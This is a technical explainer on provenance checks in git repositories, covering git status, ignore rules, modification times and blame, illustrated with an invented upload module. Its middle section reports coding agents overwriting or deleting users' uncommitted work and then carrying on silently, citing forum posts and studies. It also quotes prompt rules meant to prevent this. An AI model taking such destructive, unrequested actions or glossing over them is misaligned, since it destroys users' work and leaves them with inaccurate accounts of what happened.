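# How to tell whether code or workspace state was put there on purpose: git history, timestamps, authorship, references and tests

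## Deliberate and incidental state, and what a repository records about each

A software repository is a directory of files together with a record of how those files have changed. Most projects keep this record with git, a version control program that saves a snapshot of the directory whenever a developer runs the command for it. The files currently on disk are the working tree, which may differ from the last snapshot and usually contains both deliberate and incidental state. Deliberate state is code, settings or files that someone chose to have in their current form. Incidental state is a by-product of other work, such as debug edits, build output, abandoned drafts or files included in a snapshot by accident. Because the two can look exactly alike, developers need provenance checks, which are inspections of where a piece of state came from to judge whether it is deliberate. Coding agents,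 which are language models that read and edit files and run commands to carry out a programming request, need these checks too.

The running example is an invented repository for a small Python program that sends files to a server. A developer has asked a coding agent to tidy the upload module, `upload.py`, and the agent finds three oddities.

- Item A is the line `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37` in `upload.py`. The last snapshot contains it. The value is in seconds, and no comment explains why it is 37 and not 30.
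- Item B is the line `VERIFY_TLS = False` in the same file. The last snapshot has `True` there, so someone has edited the line on disk without recording the edit. With the setting off, the program skips the check of the server's certificate, and an impostor could receive the uploads.
- Item C is a file called `upload_old.py`, next to `upload.py`. Nobody has ever told git to record it.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether someone put the code or state there on purpose, whether anyone still wants it, and whether a request to tidy the module gives permission to change it.

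Suppose a developer chose 37 after timing uploads through a slow proxy, and the company has since retired the proxy. Item A is then deliberate, and nobody wants it any more. Item B may well be the reverse case. A developer turned verification off to test against a local server and needs it off for the rest of the afternoon, so the edit is wanted for now although nobody ever chose a program that works this way. It might seem odd to call item B incidental when a person typed `False` quite consciously, but the word applies to the state and not to the keystroke. (The boundary is not sharp. A debug edit that its author has come to rely on for a month is hard to place.)

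Permission is also a separate question, because it comes from the person who made the request. The agent could be certain that `upload_old.py` is an abandoned draft and still not know whether the person meant to include it in "the upload module". Provenance checks mainly help show whether something was deliberate. They help a little in judging whether the choice still holds, since an old choice has had more time to become outdated, and hardly at all in determining permission.

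### What git stores

Git records the state of a repository in commits. According to Git's data model documentation, a commit contains the full directory structure with the contents of every file, the identifier of its parent commit, an author with a time, a committer with a time, and a message. The first commit in a repository has no parent and a merge has two or more; following the parents backwards gives the history. When a developer asks what a commit changed, Git compares it with its parent and computes the difference, because it does not store the change itself.

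A Git commit records both an author and a committer, who are often the same person. *Viewing the Commit History*, a chapter of Git's online book, defines the author as whoever originally wrote the work and the committer as whoever last applied it. If an outsider sends in a patch and a maintainer applies it, the commit lists the outsider as author and the maintainer as committer.

Commits never change. Amending a commit creates a new one with the same parent, and the old one drops out of the branch. The old commit remains in the reflog, a local log of the commits that each branch has pointed to, until the entry expires and git may delete the commit. The reflog is not copied with the repository, so an agent working in a fresh copy cannot access versions that a colleague amended away on another machine.

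For item A, the agent can find a name, two dates, a message and whatever else changed in the same commit. For item B, it can find the earlier value, `True`, but not who changed it or why. Git has no record of item C. A separate section covers `git blame`, which traces a line to a commit.

### The states a file can be in

How much git can tell an agent about a piece of state depends on how far the state has travelled towards a commit.

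| State | What it means | What git holds |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked | The file is on disk but in neither the last commit nor the staging area | Nothing |
| Ignored | The file is untracked and its path matches a pattern in an ignore file such as `.gitignore` | Nothing about the file, though the pattern may have a history |
| Modified | A tracked file on disk differs from the version git last took in | The earlier version only |
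| Staged | `git add` has copied the content into the staging area, ready for the next commit | The content, with no author or message |
| Stashed | `git stash` has put unfinished edits aside on a stack | The content of those edits |
| Committed | The content is part of a commit | The content, parents, author, committer, times and message |

Item A is committed, item B is modified and item C is untracked. From here on, "uncommitted change" means an edit to a tracked file that no commit yet contains, so the term covers item B but not item C.

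A file can be in two of these states at once. `git add` copies the file as it stands at that moment, so a developer who stages `upload.py` and then edits it again has one version waiting for the next commit and a different one on disk. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* gives an example of this, and also warns about `git commit -a`, which stages and commits every changed tracked file. If the developer fixed a typo in another file and ran `git commit -a`, `VERIFY_TLS = False` would enter the history under the developer's name, with a message about a typo. `upload_old.py` would stay out because it is untracked, but it would be committed too if the developer ran `git add` on the whole directory first. So a commit is evidence that someone ran a command, but not necessarily that they chose each line.

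Stashing and ignoring also leave traces that are easy to misread. Git's *Stashing and Cleaning* explains that a stash takes in modified tracked files and staged changes, so that a developer can switch branches partway through a task. Stashing would move item B off disk and into the stash but by default leave item C in place, making C look more permanent than it is. Git's manual page for ignore files says they list "intentionally untracked files", but that intention is the pattern writer's. A pattern such as `*_old.py` would match item C even if its writer had never heard of that file. Patterns have no effect on files that git already tracks.

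### What git leaves out

If a developer tries 30, then 45, then 37, and commits, the repository contains only the 37. *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code*, by Negara, Vakilian and colleagues, measured how much is lost this way. In this older study, 24 Java developers let a plug-in record every edit in their programming environment over 1,652 hours. On average, a later change overwrote 37% of code changes before any commit (the match with item A is a coincidence). Some of the lost changes were developers commenting code out and back in, or undoing what they had just done, but 78% were real changes to the program. The paper gives an example very close to item A, in which a numerical factor goes from 5 to 4.9 to 4.89 in one sitting and the history keeps only the last value.

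The 37% is a rough figure. The plug-in captured commits for only 15 of the 24 developers, and 13 of the 24 were students or summer interns. The count also treats any second edit to the same small element of the program as overwriting the first, so a fair part of it may be ordinary polishing. The exact figure doesn't matter for item A, because the commit would look the same whether its author had timed six values or typed the first number that came to mind.

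The reasons for a change can also be missing from the repository. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) calls the lost reasoning behind a commit its "Decision Shadow", which includes the constraints, the alternatives the developer rejected, and the known weaknesses. Git does store a message with each commit, and by default aborts a commit whose message is empty, so *Lore* overstates the problem when it says that a commit captures only the final diff. But git accepts any text, so the message may be just "clean up utils". *Lore* proposes recording constraints and rejected alternatives in trailers, which are structured lines at the end of the message. Its single author outlines a trial with two teams but has not reported one.

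### How developers and agents consult the history

Developers still search the history for reasons. *Software History under the Lens* (Codoban, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 14 developers from 11 companies, with 13 years of experience on average, followed by a survey of 217 more. Of those surveyed, 85% found history important to their work and 61% needed it at least several times a day. Developers used recent history, up to about two weeks back, mostly to keep up with colleagues and with their own unfinished work. They used older history to find out why a piece of code is the way it is, which is the question item A raises.

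Uninformative commit messages were a problem for 66% of respondents, and 54% complained of tangled commits, which mix changes made for different purposes. Respondents still consulted the message and the diff most often to understand a commit. For the deeper rationale, the interviewees had most success asking the author or a knowledgeable colleague. The interviews also led Codoban and colleagues to count uncommitted changes as the beginning of history, although the tools of the time offered little help with them. The respondents came from Reddit and Twitter and described their own habits, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. The survey also did not check whether the reasons people recovered were correct.

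*A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) also found developers using version history to work out how and why a system had evolved. Some relied on memory instead of inspecting the history. One participant glanced at an error message and guessed that a colleague with a different version of Node, a program for running JavaScript, had committed mismatched library versions. Judging the mismatch to be incidental in this way resolved the bug quickly, but it depended on the participant having met a similar problem before.

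*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) examined 237 runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searched for the commit that had introduced a known bug. `git log`, which lists commits, and `git show`, which displays one, made up 94.0% of its git commands, and `git blame` made up 1.3%. In 54.4% of the runs, it began by listing one-line commit message subjects without diffs. An agent might behave differently when tidying a module and judging intent rather than looking for a bug. If it searched the same way, it would start from the part of the record that two thirds of the surveyed developers found uninformative, and a list of commits on the current branch would not show it items B and C.

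### When a signal is worth something

Whatever a provenance check turns up is a signal, and its value lies in a comparison. The likelihood ratio of a signal is how much more probable the signal is if the state is deliberate than if it is incidental:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | deliberate) ÷ P(signal | incidental)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the state is deliberate, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is incidental, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

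Suppose there are 200 odd-looking constants, 100 deliberate and 100 incidental, and 80 in each group have no comment beside them (the numbers are made up). If an agent finds a constant without a comment, it is one of 160, of which 80 are deliberate. The chance that it is deliberate is 50%, the same as before the agent checked for a comment, because the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. An agent that considers only the incidental constants might delete this one because most of them have no comment, but a missing comment isn't evidence either way when deliberate constants lack comments just as often.

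Now suppose the commit message explains the value for 30 of the deliberate constants and 3 of the incidental ones. The ratio is 10, and 30 of the 33 constants with such a message, or 91%, are deliberate. The lack of an explanation is much weaker evidence. It occurs with 70 deliberate constants and 97 incidental ones, a ratio of about 0.72, which lowers the chance that a constant is deliberate only from 50% to 42%. Real checks produce several signals at once, and the section on weighing them shows how to calculate their combined effect.

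### Two ways to be wrong

An agent can remove something that someone put there on purpose. It might round 37 down to 30 because 30 looks tidier, and some weeks later uploads from one slow office begin to fail. The old value is still in the parent commit, so anyone can restore it once they have traced the failures to that change. Items B and C can't be restored this way. If the agent deletes `upload_old.py` and it turns out to have been the only copy of a half-finished rewrite, git cannot recover it.

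The opposite error is to preserve or copy something accidental. The agent might commit `VERIFY_TLS = False` along with its own edits, or take the line for a project convention and repeat it in a new download module. Besides keeping or spreading the insecure setting, this gives the accident an author, a date, a message and perhaps a second file that agrees with it. The next developer or agent to check the line's provenance will find signals that usually go with deliberate state. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can split a large change into well-organised commits, raises the related worry that agents can end up reading history written by other agents, and that poor organisation may make that history less useful. The benchmark measured only how well agents write history, so the effect on later readers remains a conjecture.

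## Checking uncommitted files: git status, ignore rules and modification times

The first check on an oddity is whether any commit contains it. Items B and C are outside the last commit. They are harder to judge than item A because they have no recorded author or message, and easier to destroy because there may be no other copy. *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, replaced a user's local code with old code from the repository. The user searched the reflog, the stash and git's leftover objects and found nothing useful. The account is unverified, but the failed search is plausible because git can only recover content it has stored.

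Evidence about uncommitted state has to come from the files themselves and the file system. An agent should collect it before editing anything, because its first save to `upload.py` will replace the file's mtime, the recorded time of the last change to its contents.

### The first five commands

None of these commands changes a file in the working tree. The order runs from the widest view to the narrowest.

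| Command | What it shows | What a result may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Which files differ between the last commit, the staging area and the disk | A modified or untracked file has no commit that could explain it |
| `git diff` | Edits on disk that nobody has staged | Stray `print` calls around the edit point to debugging; matching changes elsewhere point to unfinished work |
| `git diff --staged` | Edits waiting for the next commit | Someone ran `git add` and probably means to commit something in the file |
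| `git stash list` | Sets of edits that someone put aside | If a stash contains the same edit, someone may be reusing it |
| `git check-ignore -v` | The ignore pattern that matches a given file | A broad pattern covers a kind of file; an exact name shows that someone had this file in mind |

In the example, `git status --short --ignored` prints four lines:

```
 M upload.py
?? upload_old.py
!! connect_debug.log
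!! upload_debug.log
```

The first column shows the state of the staging area and the second shows the state of the disk, so the space before `M` means that nobody has staged the edit. `??` marks an untracked file and `!!` marks an ignored one. The logs appear only with the `--ignored` option, and they turn out to be the best clue to item B. The long form of `git status` also reports a merge or rebase in progress, in which case a modified file may contain changes from another branch rather than a manual edit.

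A file can differ from the last commit even when `git status` is clean. Developers can use `git update-index` with `--assume-unchanged` or `--skip-worktree` to set a flag on a tracked file that stops git from reporting edits to it. Some do this to hide a private setting from `git status`. `git ls-files -v` shows these flags. If `upload.py` has an uncommitted `VERIFY_TLS = False`, a flag on the file would be fairly good evidence that someone wanted that setting to stay on that machine.

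Git can also list a file as modified when nobody has edited it, for example because its line endings or permissions changed. Aident's *Codex Git LFS Files Look Modified?*, a vendor's blog post, describes another case involving Git LFS, an extension that commits small pointers in place of large files. Git still had the pointers' 131-byte size on record, although the full files were on disk. The post warns against telling an agent to make the status list empty, because the list may also include real edits.

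For item B, `git diff` shows only `True` changing to `False`, and `git diff --staged` is empty. A partly staged file would be better evidence of intent. `git add -p` lets a developer stage edits piece by piece, so if other edits to `upload.py` were staged and this line was not, someone probably looked at the line and left it out. Staging a whole file is weaker evidence, because one command can stage everything in the directory. Neither `git diff` nor `git diff --staged` shows untracked files such as item C.

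The example's stash list is empty, which is almost no evidence either way. An entry would have been more useful than it looks, because Git's manual says that git stores each one as a commit. It therefore has a name and a date, even if its automatic message gives only the branch and the latest commit. `git stash show -p` displays the edits. `git stash apply` restores them and keeps the entry in the list, while `git stash pop` normally removes it. If the list held an entry with the same `False`, the most likely explanation would be that a developer regularly turns verification off and keeps the edit ready.

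### Ignore rules as evidence

`git check-ignore -v connect_debug.log` prints `.gitignore:4:*.log`, which gives the file holding the pattern, the line number and the pattern, followed by the name of the ignored file. The location matters because git reads patterns from several places. Developers normally commit `.gitignore`, so the whole team shares its patterns and git records their history. Patterns in `.git/info/exclude` apply only to one copy of the repository, and a third, personal file applies to every repository a user works in. The line `/upload_old.py` in `.git/info/exclude` would show that someone on this machine knew about item C and chose to leave it there.

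(With `-v` the command also prints patterns that begin with an exclamation mark. These exempt a file from an earlier pattern, so a line of output does not always mean that git ignores the file.)

The command prints nothing for `upload_old.py`, so no ignore pattern matches it. This is almost useless as evidence of intent. A developer who plans to add the file later has no reason to ignore it, and one who has forgotten it wouldn't have thought to, so the likelihood ratio must be near 1.

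Ignored files aren't necessarily disposable either. Projects often ignore a file of passwords because it has to exist on each machine but must stay out of the history. If a developer switches to a branch that contains a file at the same path, Git by default overwrites the ignored file without warning. If the file is untracked but not ignored, Git stops the switch instead. `git clean` deletes ordinary untracked files but leaves ignored ones alone unless the user adds an option. Item C is therefore safe from a branch switch but could be deleted by `git clean`.

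### How a file gets its modification time

When a program writes to a file, the operating system sets the file's mtime to the current time. Reading or renaming the file doesn't change its mtime. Programs can also set the mtime to any value, which is how copying tools preserve old times. Each file has a single mtime for all its contents, and every write replaces the previous value. The mtime of `upload.py` therefore shows when something last saved the file, but the line in item B could be older.

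Git does not store mtimes. According to Git's data model documentation, a directory entry holds a name, a file type and the identifier of the content. So whenever git writes a file to disk, the file gets the time of writing:

1. `git clone` writes every file, and all of them end up with times a few moments apart, whatever their age.
2. A branch switch rewrites only the files that differ between the two branches. These get the time of the switch and the rest keep their old times.
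3. Restoring a single file with `git checkout` or `git restore` gives it the time of the command if git has to rewrite it.

After a few weeks of this, a file that nobody has edited for three years can look newer than one from last Tuesday. The behaviour suits build tools such as `make`, which recompile a source file when it is newer than the compiled output. If git restored an old version with its old mtime, `make` would not recompile it. The mtime is therefore useless for item A, and the agent should look at the commit's author and committer dates, which survive cloning.

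Mtimes are more reliable for uncommitted files. When a developer switches branches, Git leaves untracked files alone and either keeps an edited file as it is or aborts the switch, so the mtimes of items B and C would survive ordinary branch switches. Stashing is the main exception. It restores the committed version of `upload.py`, and applying the stash writes the edit again, so each step sets the mtime to the current time. If the stash includes untracked files, applying it also gives item C a new mtime.

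Other tools change mtimes in their own ways.

| Event | mtime afterwards |
|---|---|
| A formatter rewrites files | Time of the run, often shared by many files |
| A user copies a file with `cp` | Time of the copy; `cp -p` keeps the original time |
| A sync tool transfers files | Depends on the settings: `rsync -a` keeps the original times, plain `rsync` does not |
| A user unpacks a `tar` archive | By default, the time stored in the archive |
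| A build tool makes a container image | The time stored in the image, which some tools set to one fixed date to make builds repeatable |

A file that arrived this morning can therefore have an old mtime. On Linux and macOS, a second timestamp, the ctime, helps detect this. The system updates it whenever a file's contents or attributes change, and ordinary programs cannot set it to a chosen value. A file with an mtime from six weeks ago and a ctime from this morning probably came from an archive or a sync, although changing its permissions this morning would produce the same timestamps.

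### How git uses modification times

Git uses mtimes to help decide whether it needs to read a file. When it stages a file or writes one to disk, it records the file's size, mtime and a few other attributes alongside the identifier of the content. `git status` compares this record with the file on disk. If everything matches, git treats the file as unchanged and doesn't open it. If something differs, git reads the file and compares the contents. Identical contents count as unmodified even if the mtime has changed, so running `touch upload.py`, which only updates the mtime, does not make the file show up as modified.

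The shortcut has a gap, which Git's technical documentation calls the racy git problem. Suppose someone stages `upload.py` and within the same tick of the file system's clock changes 37 to 30. The size is the same and so is the mtime, and git would miss the edit. Its remedy is to compare the contents of any file whose mtime is not older than its own last set of notes. (Changing `True` to `False` adds a byte, so the size would give that edit away.)

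Git uses a file's mtime to decide whether to look closer, then checks the contents to determine whether the file changed. An agent judging intent should treat mtimes the same way.

### When modification times still help

Mtimes are most useful for comparing files that no tool has rewritten in bulk. A debugging session tends to leave several files behind at once, such as a scratch script, a saved server response and a log. If three untracked files were last modified within a minute of each other, they probably come from the same piece of work, and if one has an obvious purpose, it helps explain the others.

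The inference fails when one tool wrote all the files, which can be checked quickly by looking at nearby tracked files. If a hundred of them were modified in the same minute, the cause was a clone, a formatter run or an unpacked archive. If their times are scattered and only the suspicious files have matching times, a person or an agent was probably working on the suspicious ones. RepoClean resets all file times to remove such clues, so an agent can't count on having them.

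### The Codex rule on other people's changes

The diff and modification times often don't show who made an uncommitted change. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that gives the agent rules for this case. In a "dirty" working tree, meaning one with uncommitted changes, the agent must never revert existing changes it did not make unless the user explicitly asks, "since these changes were made by the user". It should ignore such changes in unrelated files, but read them carefully and work with them in files it has touched recently. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it must stop immediately and ask. The prompt also forbids `git reset --hard` and `git checkout --`, which discard uncommitted changes, unless the user has requested or approved them.

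The rule dates back at least to October 2025, when nearly all of it appeared in the same words in *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* (2025), a prompt file in a modified copy of the Codex source code. It may have softened since. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Codex*, a guide to running DeepSeek's models inside Codex, includes what looks like a later Codex prompt, in which changes "belong to the user unless you know otherwise", though this is second-hand evidence of OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to a newer model family, has no rule about dirty working trees, though one of its sample prompts tells the model to stop and check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions. The guide covers general use of the models, so the omission does not show that Codex has dropped the rule.

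Unfamiliar uncommitted changes are often the user's. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed an existing collection of real coding sessions and found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of them. Tools also change the working tree. Package managers rewrite lock files and test runs save output, sometimes because the agent itself ran the command. An unfamiliar edit may also come from another agent. OpenAI's *Prompting* notes that users can run several Codex threads at once and advises them not to let two threads modify the same files. In *Agent rules for git*, the developer steipete (2025) warns agents that others are often editing adjacent files and tells them to stop and coordinate when in doubt about unfinished work. An agent that starts a new session without a record of the previous one may also mistake its own earlier edits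 for the user's.

According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, Codex can also create an additional working tree for a task, and the user may base it on the current branch with its unstaged changes. The edits in the new working tree would still be the user's, but I expect the edited files' mtimes to date from when the copy was made.

The rule makes sense even where its premise is false, because preserving a lock file that a package manager rewrote only leaves the developer with a slightly untidy diff, whereas reverting the only copy of somebody's work destroys it. Under the softer wording in DeepSeek's copy, the agent still protects that work but can take evidence into account. An agent that runs `git status` before and after each command can tell which command caused a new change, so it need not stop to ask about a lock file that its own command just changed.

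The rule assigns a change to an owner, but it can't establish whether the change was deliberate, because a temporary debug edit belongs to the user as much as a considered one does. An agent that follows the rule will correctly leave `VERIFY_TLS = False` on disk, but the agent should not conclude that the setting is deliberate and commit it.

### What happens to uncommitted work in practice

A written rule also does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that whenever files change during a run, Codex restores them to the previous commit as "clean up". The post does not give the Codex version or the prompt.

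In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues. The reports cover 13 agent products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

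Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Of the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 23% were total losses and 17% were permanent partial losses (the paper's example is work not yet committed to git). Another 31% were easy to repair, for instance with `git checkout`, and 29% took substantial effort. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent deleted all the project's code despite instructions to delete only the files it had created.

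People tend to publish reports of sessions that went badly, so these percentages describe the reports and don't give a rate of accidents per session. The reports are still relevant to the Codex rule, because in 56 of the 290 the model either ignored an instruction or lost it from its context during a long session. Zhong and colleagues conclude that written instructions cannot reliably prevent such mistakes. They propose a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent which files each command has affected. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

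An agent can also defer too much to an edit. SWE-Touch, a benchmark that Tan and colleagues released in August 2026, measures how agents cope when a simulated user edits the code in the middle of a task. The main experiment used 200 bug-fixing tasks and nine models, with three runs per condition. Up to three times in a run, when the agent opened the relevant code, the benchmark applied a small, plausible edit, about seven changed lines on average, along with a message from the user. The researchers had checked that each edit conflicted with the task by confirming that the reference solution failed the tests with the edit in place.

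The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Newer models have since appeared. In 63.3% of the runs where a model failed with the edit but had solved the same task without it, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Interruption alone does not explain the losses, because harmless edits in a control condition changed the average for seven models by only 0.1 points. Announcing the edit did not reliably help either, as three of the four models compared did worse with the edit and a message than with a silent edit.

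The 63.3% can include runs that were not errors, because the score depends only on whether the tests pass. An agent that left the user's edit alone and asked about it would get no credit, although the Codex rule requires roughly that. The edits were also designed to conflict, which most real user edits presumably are not. The result still shows that many agents build on a line because it is there, without checking whether it fits the task. In the example, such an agent would tidy `upload.py` around `VERIFY_TLS = False` and perhaps write a comment to justify it.

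### Applying the checks to items B and C

The mtimes complete the picture for item B:

| File | State | mtime |
|---|---|---|
| `connect_debug.log` | Ignored | Last night, 21:41 |
| `upload.py` | Modified | Last night, 21:44 |
| `upload_debug.log` | Ignored | Last night, 21:46 |
| `upload_old.py` | Untracked | Six weeks ago |

The other tracked files have older, scattered modification times, so a clone or a formatter run is an unlikely explanation. Something saved `upload.py` between two debug logs, and the file's only uncommitted change turns off a check that often gets in the way of testing against a local server. This evidence is much more probable if the edit is incidental than if someone meant it to be part of the program. The logs could strengthen the case, for instance if the first ended in a certificate error and the second in a successful upload. But the modification time shows when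 the file was last saved, not when that line was changed, so the `False` may have been there before last night.

The same timing suggests the developer may not have finished. The agent should leave the line unchanged on disk, keep it out of any commit (`git add -p` makes this possible) and tell the developer that verification is off.

The agent has less evidence about item C. No other file shares its mtime, and its ctime is also six weeks old, so it did not arrive recently from an archive. The name suggests an old copy of `upload.py`. To test that, the agent can run `git hash-object upload_old.py` to compute the content's git identifier, then search the history for it with `git log --all --find-object=<identifier>`. A match would mean that some commit already holds the same text, so deleting the file would lose only its name and location. In the example the search finds nothing, so no commit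 holds the exact contents of `upload_old.py`.

The file has been in the status list for six weeks without anyone adding it, which suggests that nobody means it to be part of the program, but someone may still want it. A developer who keeps a private copy to consult during a rewrite would leave the same traces as one who forgot about an abandoned draft, so an agent that deletes the file might be deleting something the developer still uses.

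## Tracing a line to its origin with git blame

Item A is in the last commit, so git has a record of how it got there, and the agent's next task is to find the commit responsible. `git blame` prints the last commit that changed each line of a file. In the example below, `-s` leaves out names and dates and `-L` limits the output to two lines:

```
$ git blame -s -L 12,13 upload.py
8c41d7e2 12) UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37
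00000000 13) VERIFY_TLS = False
```

The zeros beside item B mean that no commit contains the line as it stands on disk. The agent can trace the committed `True` by running `git blame HEAD -- upload.py`, where `HEAD` is the last commit. The command stops with an error for item C because the last commit has no file of that name.

For item A, `git blame` reports commit `8c41d7e2`. `git show 8c41d7e2` shows that this commit applied a code formatter to the whole project, which explains the spaces in the line but not the number 37. An agent that stopped here might wrongly conclude that nobody chose 37.

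### How the command works

1. The command starts with the current file, and every line still needs an origin.
2. It compares the file with the version in the parent commit, line by line, as `git diff` does.
3. A line that is the same in both versions is at least as old as the parent, so the command passes it back. It assigns the other lines to the commit in hand.
4. It repeats this with the parent and the lines it passed back. If it reaches a commit without a parent, it assigns all remaining lines to that commit.

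At a merge, `git blame` traces a line back through a parent that contains it. It attributes a line to the merge itself only if the line matches none of the parents, as when a developer wrote it while resolving a conflict. Git's manual page for `git blame` describes the `--first-parent` option, which follows only the first parent of each merge and so shows when a line entered the main branch, not when someone first wrote it.

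Three commits in the example have changed item A's line:

| Commit | The line after the commit | What the commit did |
|---|---|---|
| `19ad6f30` | `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT=30;` | Created the file |
| `b52e90c4` | `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT=37;` | Changed the value |
| `8c41d7e2` | `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37` | Ran the formatter |

Git blame stops at the formatter's commit because that commit changed the line by two spaces and a semicolon. It compares only text, so removing a semicolon counts as much as choosing a new timeout. It can also miss a change in what a line does. If someone edited the upload function to read the value in minutes, line 12 would have a new effect, but git blame would still show the same commit.

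The result also depends on how git matches old lines to new ones. A line such as `return None` may occur ten times in a file, and when the code around it changes, git can reasonably match the copies in several ways. The manual lists four comparison algorithms, which can assign such a line to different commits. An unusual line like item A's has only one plausible match.

### Looking past formatting commits

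The `-w` option ignores whitespace when comparing versions, which is enough when a formatter has only changed spacing. It doesn't help with item A because of the semicolon, or when a formatter splits a long line or changes the quotation marks. In Python, `-w` can hide too much, because indentation determines which block a line belongs to. A commit that moved a line under an `if` may have changed when that line runs, and `-w` would skip it.

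A more general remedy is to tell git to skip the commit:

```
$ git blame -s --ignore-rev 8c41d7e2 -L 12,12 upload.py
b52e90c4 12) UPLOAD_TIMEOUT = 37
```

This is the commit that changed 30 to 37. Projects that reformat their code often list the commits to skip in a file, commonly named `.git-blame-ignore-revs`. Git reads that file only if someone passes it with `--ignore-revs-file` or sets it in git's configuration, so an agent should look for it before trusting plain blame.

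When `git blame` skips a commit, it has to guess where some lines came from. According to the manual, it blames the affected lines on the previous commit that changed "that line or nearby lines", so the commit it names may have changed only a neighbouring line. The option `blame.markIgnoredLines` puts a question mark beside each line that git reassigned, and `blame.markUnblamableLines` puts an asterisk beside each line that it could not reassign. Both are off by default, so guesses normally look the same as certain answers.

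The other risk is that the skipped commit did more than reformat. If the developer who ran the formatter also changed a timeout, skipping the commit would hide that choice. Before skipping a commit, the agent should look at the line in its diff, even if the commit is on the project's list.

The agent can also repeat the search by hand. `git blame 8c41d7e2^ -- upload.py` shows the file as it was in the parent of the formatting commit (`^` means "parent of"). This takes longer, but the agent sees the old line and can judge whether it is the same one. The method works for any commit that turns out to be irrelevant to the line's origin.

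### Moved, copied and renamed code

If a commit swaps two blocks in a file, plain `git blame` traces one block back to the parent but attributes the other to that commit, as if it were new. The `-M` option detects moves within a file. `-C` also searches other files changed in the same commit. If `-C` is given twice, it also searches other files in the commit that created the file. If it is given three times, it searches other files in any commit, which can be slow in a large repository.

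Both options have a minimum size so that they don't match short, common pieces of text. By default, `-M` needs 20 letters and digits and `-C` needs 40, but Item A's line has only 15. If someone had moved it on its own from a settings file into `upload.py`, neither option would find the move unless the agent lowered the limit, for example with `-C10`. Lower limits produce more false matches. If the line had moved as part of a larger block, the whole block would count towards the limit.

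Even above the limit, the results can be unstable. dmg (2018), in *behaviour of git-blame -M -C (maybe a bug?)*, reported a test repository with four commits, the second of which moved code into a new file. `git blame -M -C` handled the move correctly at first, but after the fourth commit it assigned several more lines to the second commit, even though the fourth commit had not modified them. The message received no reply, and git may have changed since 2018. An agent that gets a surprising result from these options can check whether the blamed commit's diff contains the line.

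If `-C` traced the 37 to a download module, the reason for the number would have to come from there, and the person who copied it might never have thought about the value. Both the commit that made the copy and the commit that first set the value would be worth reading.

Renaming is less of a problem because git blame follows a file through a rename automatically, and the manual says there is currently no option to turn this off. But Git recognises a rename by how similar the two files are, so if a developer renames a file and rewrites most of it in one commit, blame traces its lines no further back than that commit. `-C` may recover the history of the larger blocks that survived. `git log upload.py` stops at a rename unless the agent adds `--follow`, so an agent that switches between the two commands can get histories of different lengths.

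### Small edits to a long line

Suppose item A were part of a longer line, such as `send(path, timeout=37, retries=3)`. If someone later changed `retries` to 5, git blame would attribute the whole line to that commit, including `timeout=37`.

In *Mining Software Repositories for Accurate Authorship*, Meng, Miller and colleagues measured how often a line has history before its last edit. Their tool, git-author, pairs each deleted line with a similar added line and treats the pair as one line that changed, so it can look past the last edit and collect every commit that changed the line. In five open-source projects with about 20 million lines in total, including the Linux kernel and the GCC compiler, 8% to 13% of lines had more than one commit in their history, and 6% to 9% had more than one author.

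So for roughly nine lines in ten, the last commit to touch the line was also the first, and git-author found nothing that plain blame had missed. For the other tenth, blame may still give the right commit, because the last change may well be the one that matters. The share of lines with earlier changes may be higher than a tenth for odd constants, because people tune timeouts more often than they edit closing brackets, and because git-author stops when a line appears to be new, so it can miss the history of a line that came from another file.

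Git-author also divides the credit for a line by character, which would give a strange result on item A. The change from 30 to 37 replaced only one digit, so git-author would credit the 3 to the commit that created the file and the 7 to the commit that changed the value.

Blaming each token separately avoids this. A token is a unit of code such as a name, a number or a bracket. cregit, the tool that dmg maintains, tracks history at this level. The files in dmg's test repository illustrate the method by putting one token on each line, so that ordinary `git blame` reports a commit for each token. For item A, this would attribute the name `UPLOAD_TIMEOUT` to `19ad6f30` and the number 37 to `b52e90c4`. The formatter's change would not appear, because adding spaces and removing a semicolon leaves no new token. Token-level blame still finds only the last change to each token. It also needs a converted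 copy of the repository, which an agent is unlikely to find ready. For a single line, running blame again from the parent commit gives much the same information.

### Shallow clones

A shallow clone is a copy of a repository that contains only its recent commits. Automated build systems often make one to save time, and an agent on a remote server may be working in one. The oldest commit in the copy appears to have no parent, so git blame wrongly assigns every older line to that commit and shows its name and date.

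`git blame` puts a caret in front of a commit when its search reaches the end of the available history. By default it also marks a project's true first commit this way, so an agent that sees a caret needs to check further. `git rev-parse --is-shallow-repository` prints `true` if the repository is a shallow clone, and `git fetch --unshallow` downloads the missing commits if the server is reachable. According to the manual, the caret also appears when a user limits the search with an option such as `--since=3.weeks`.

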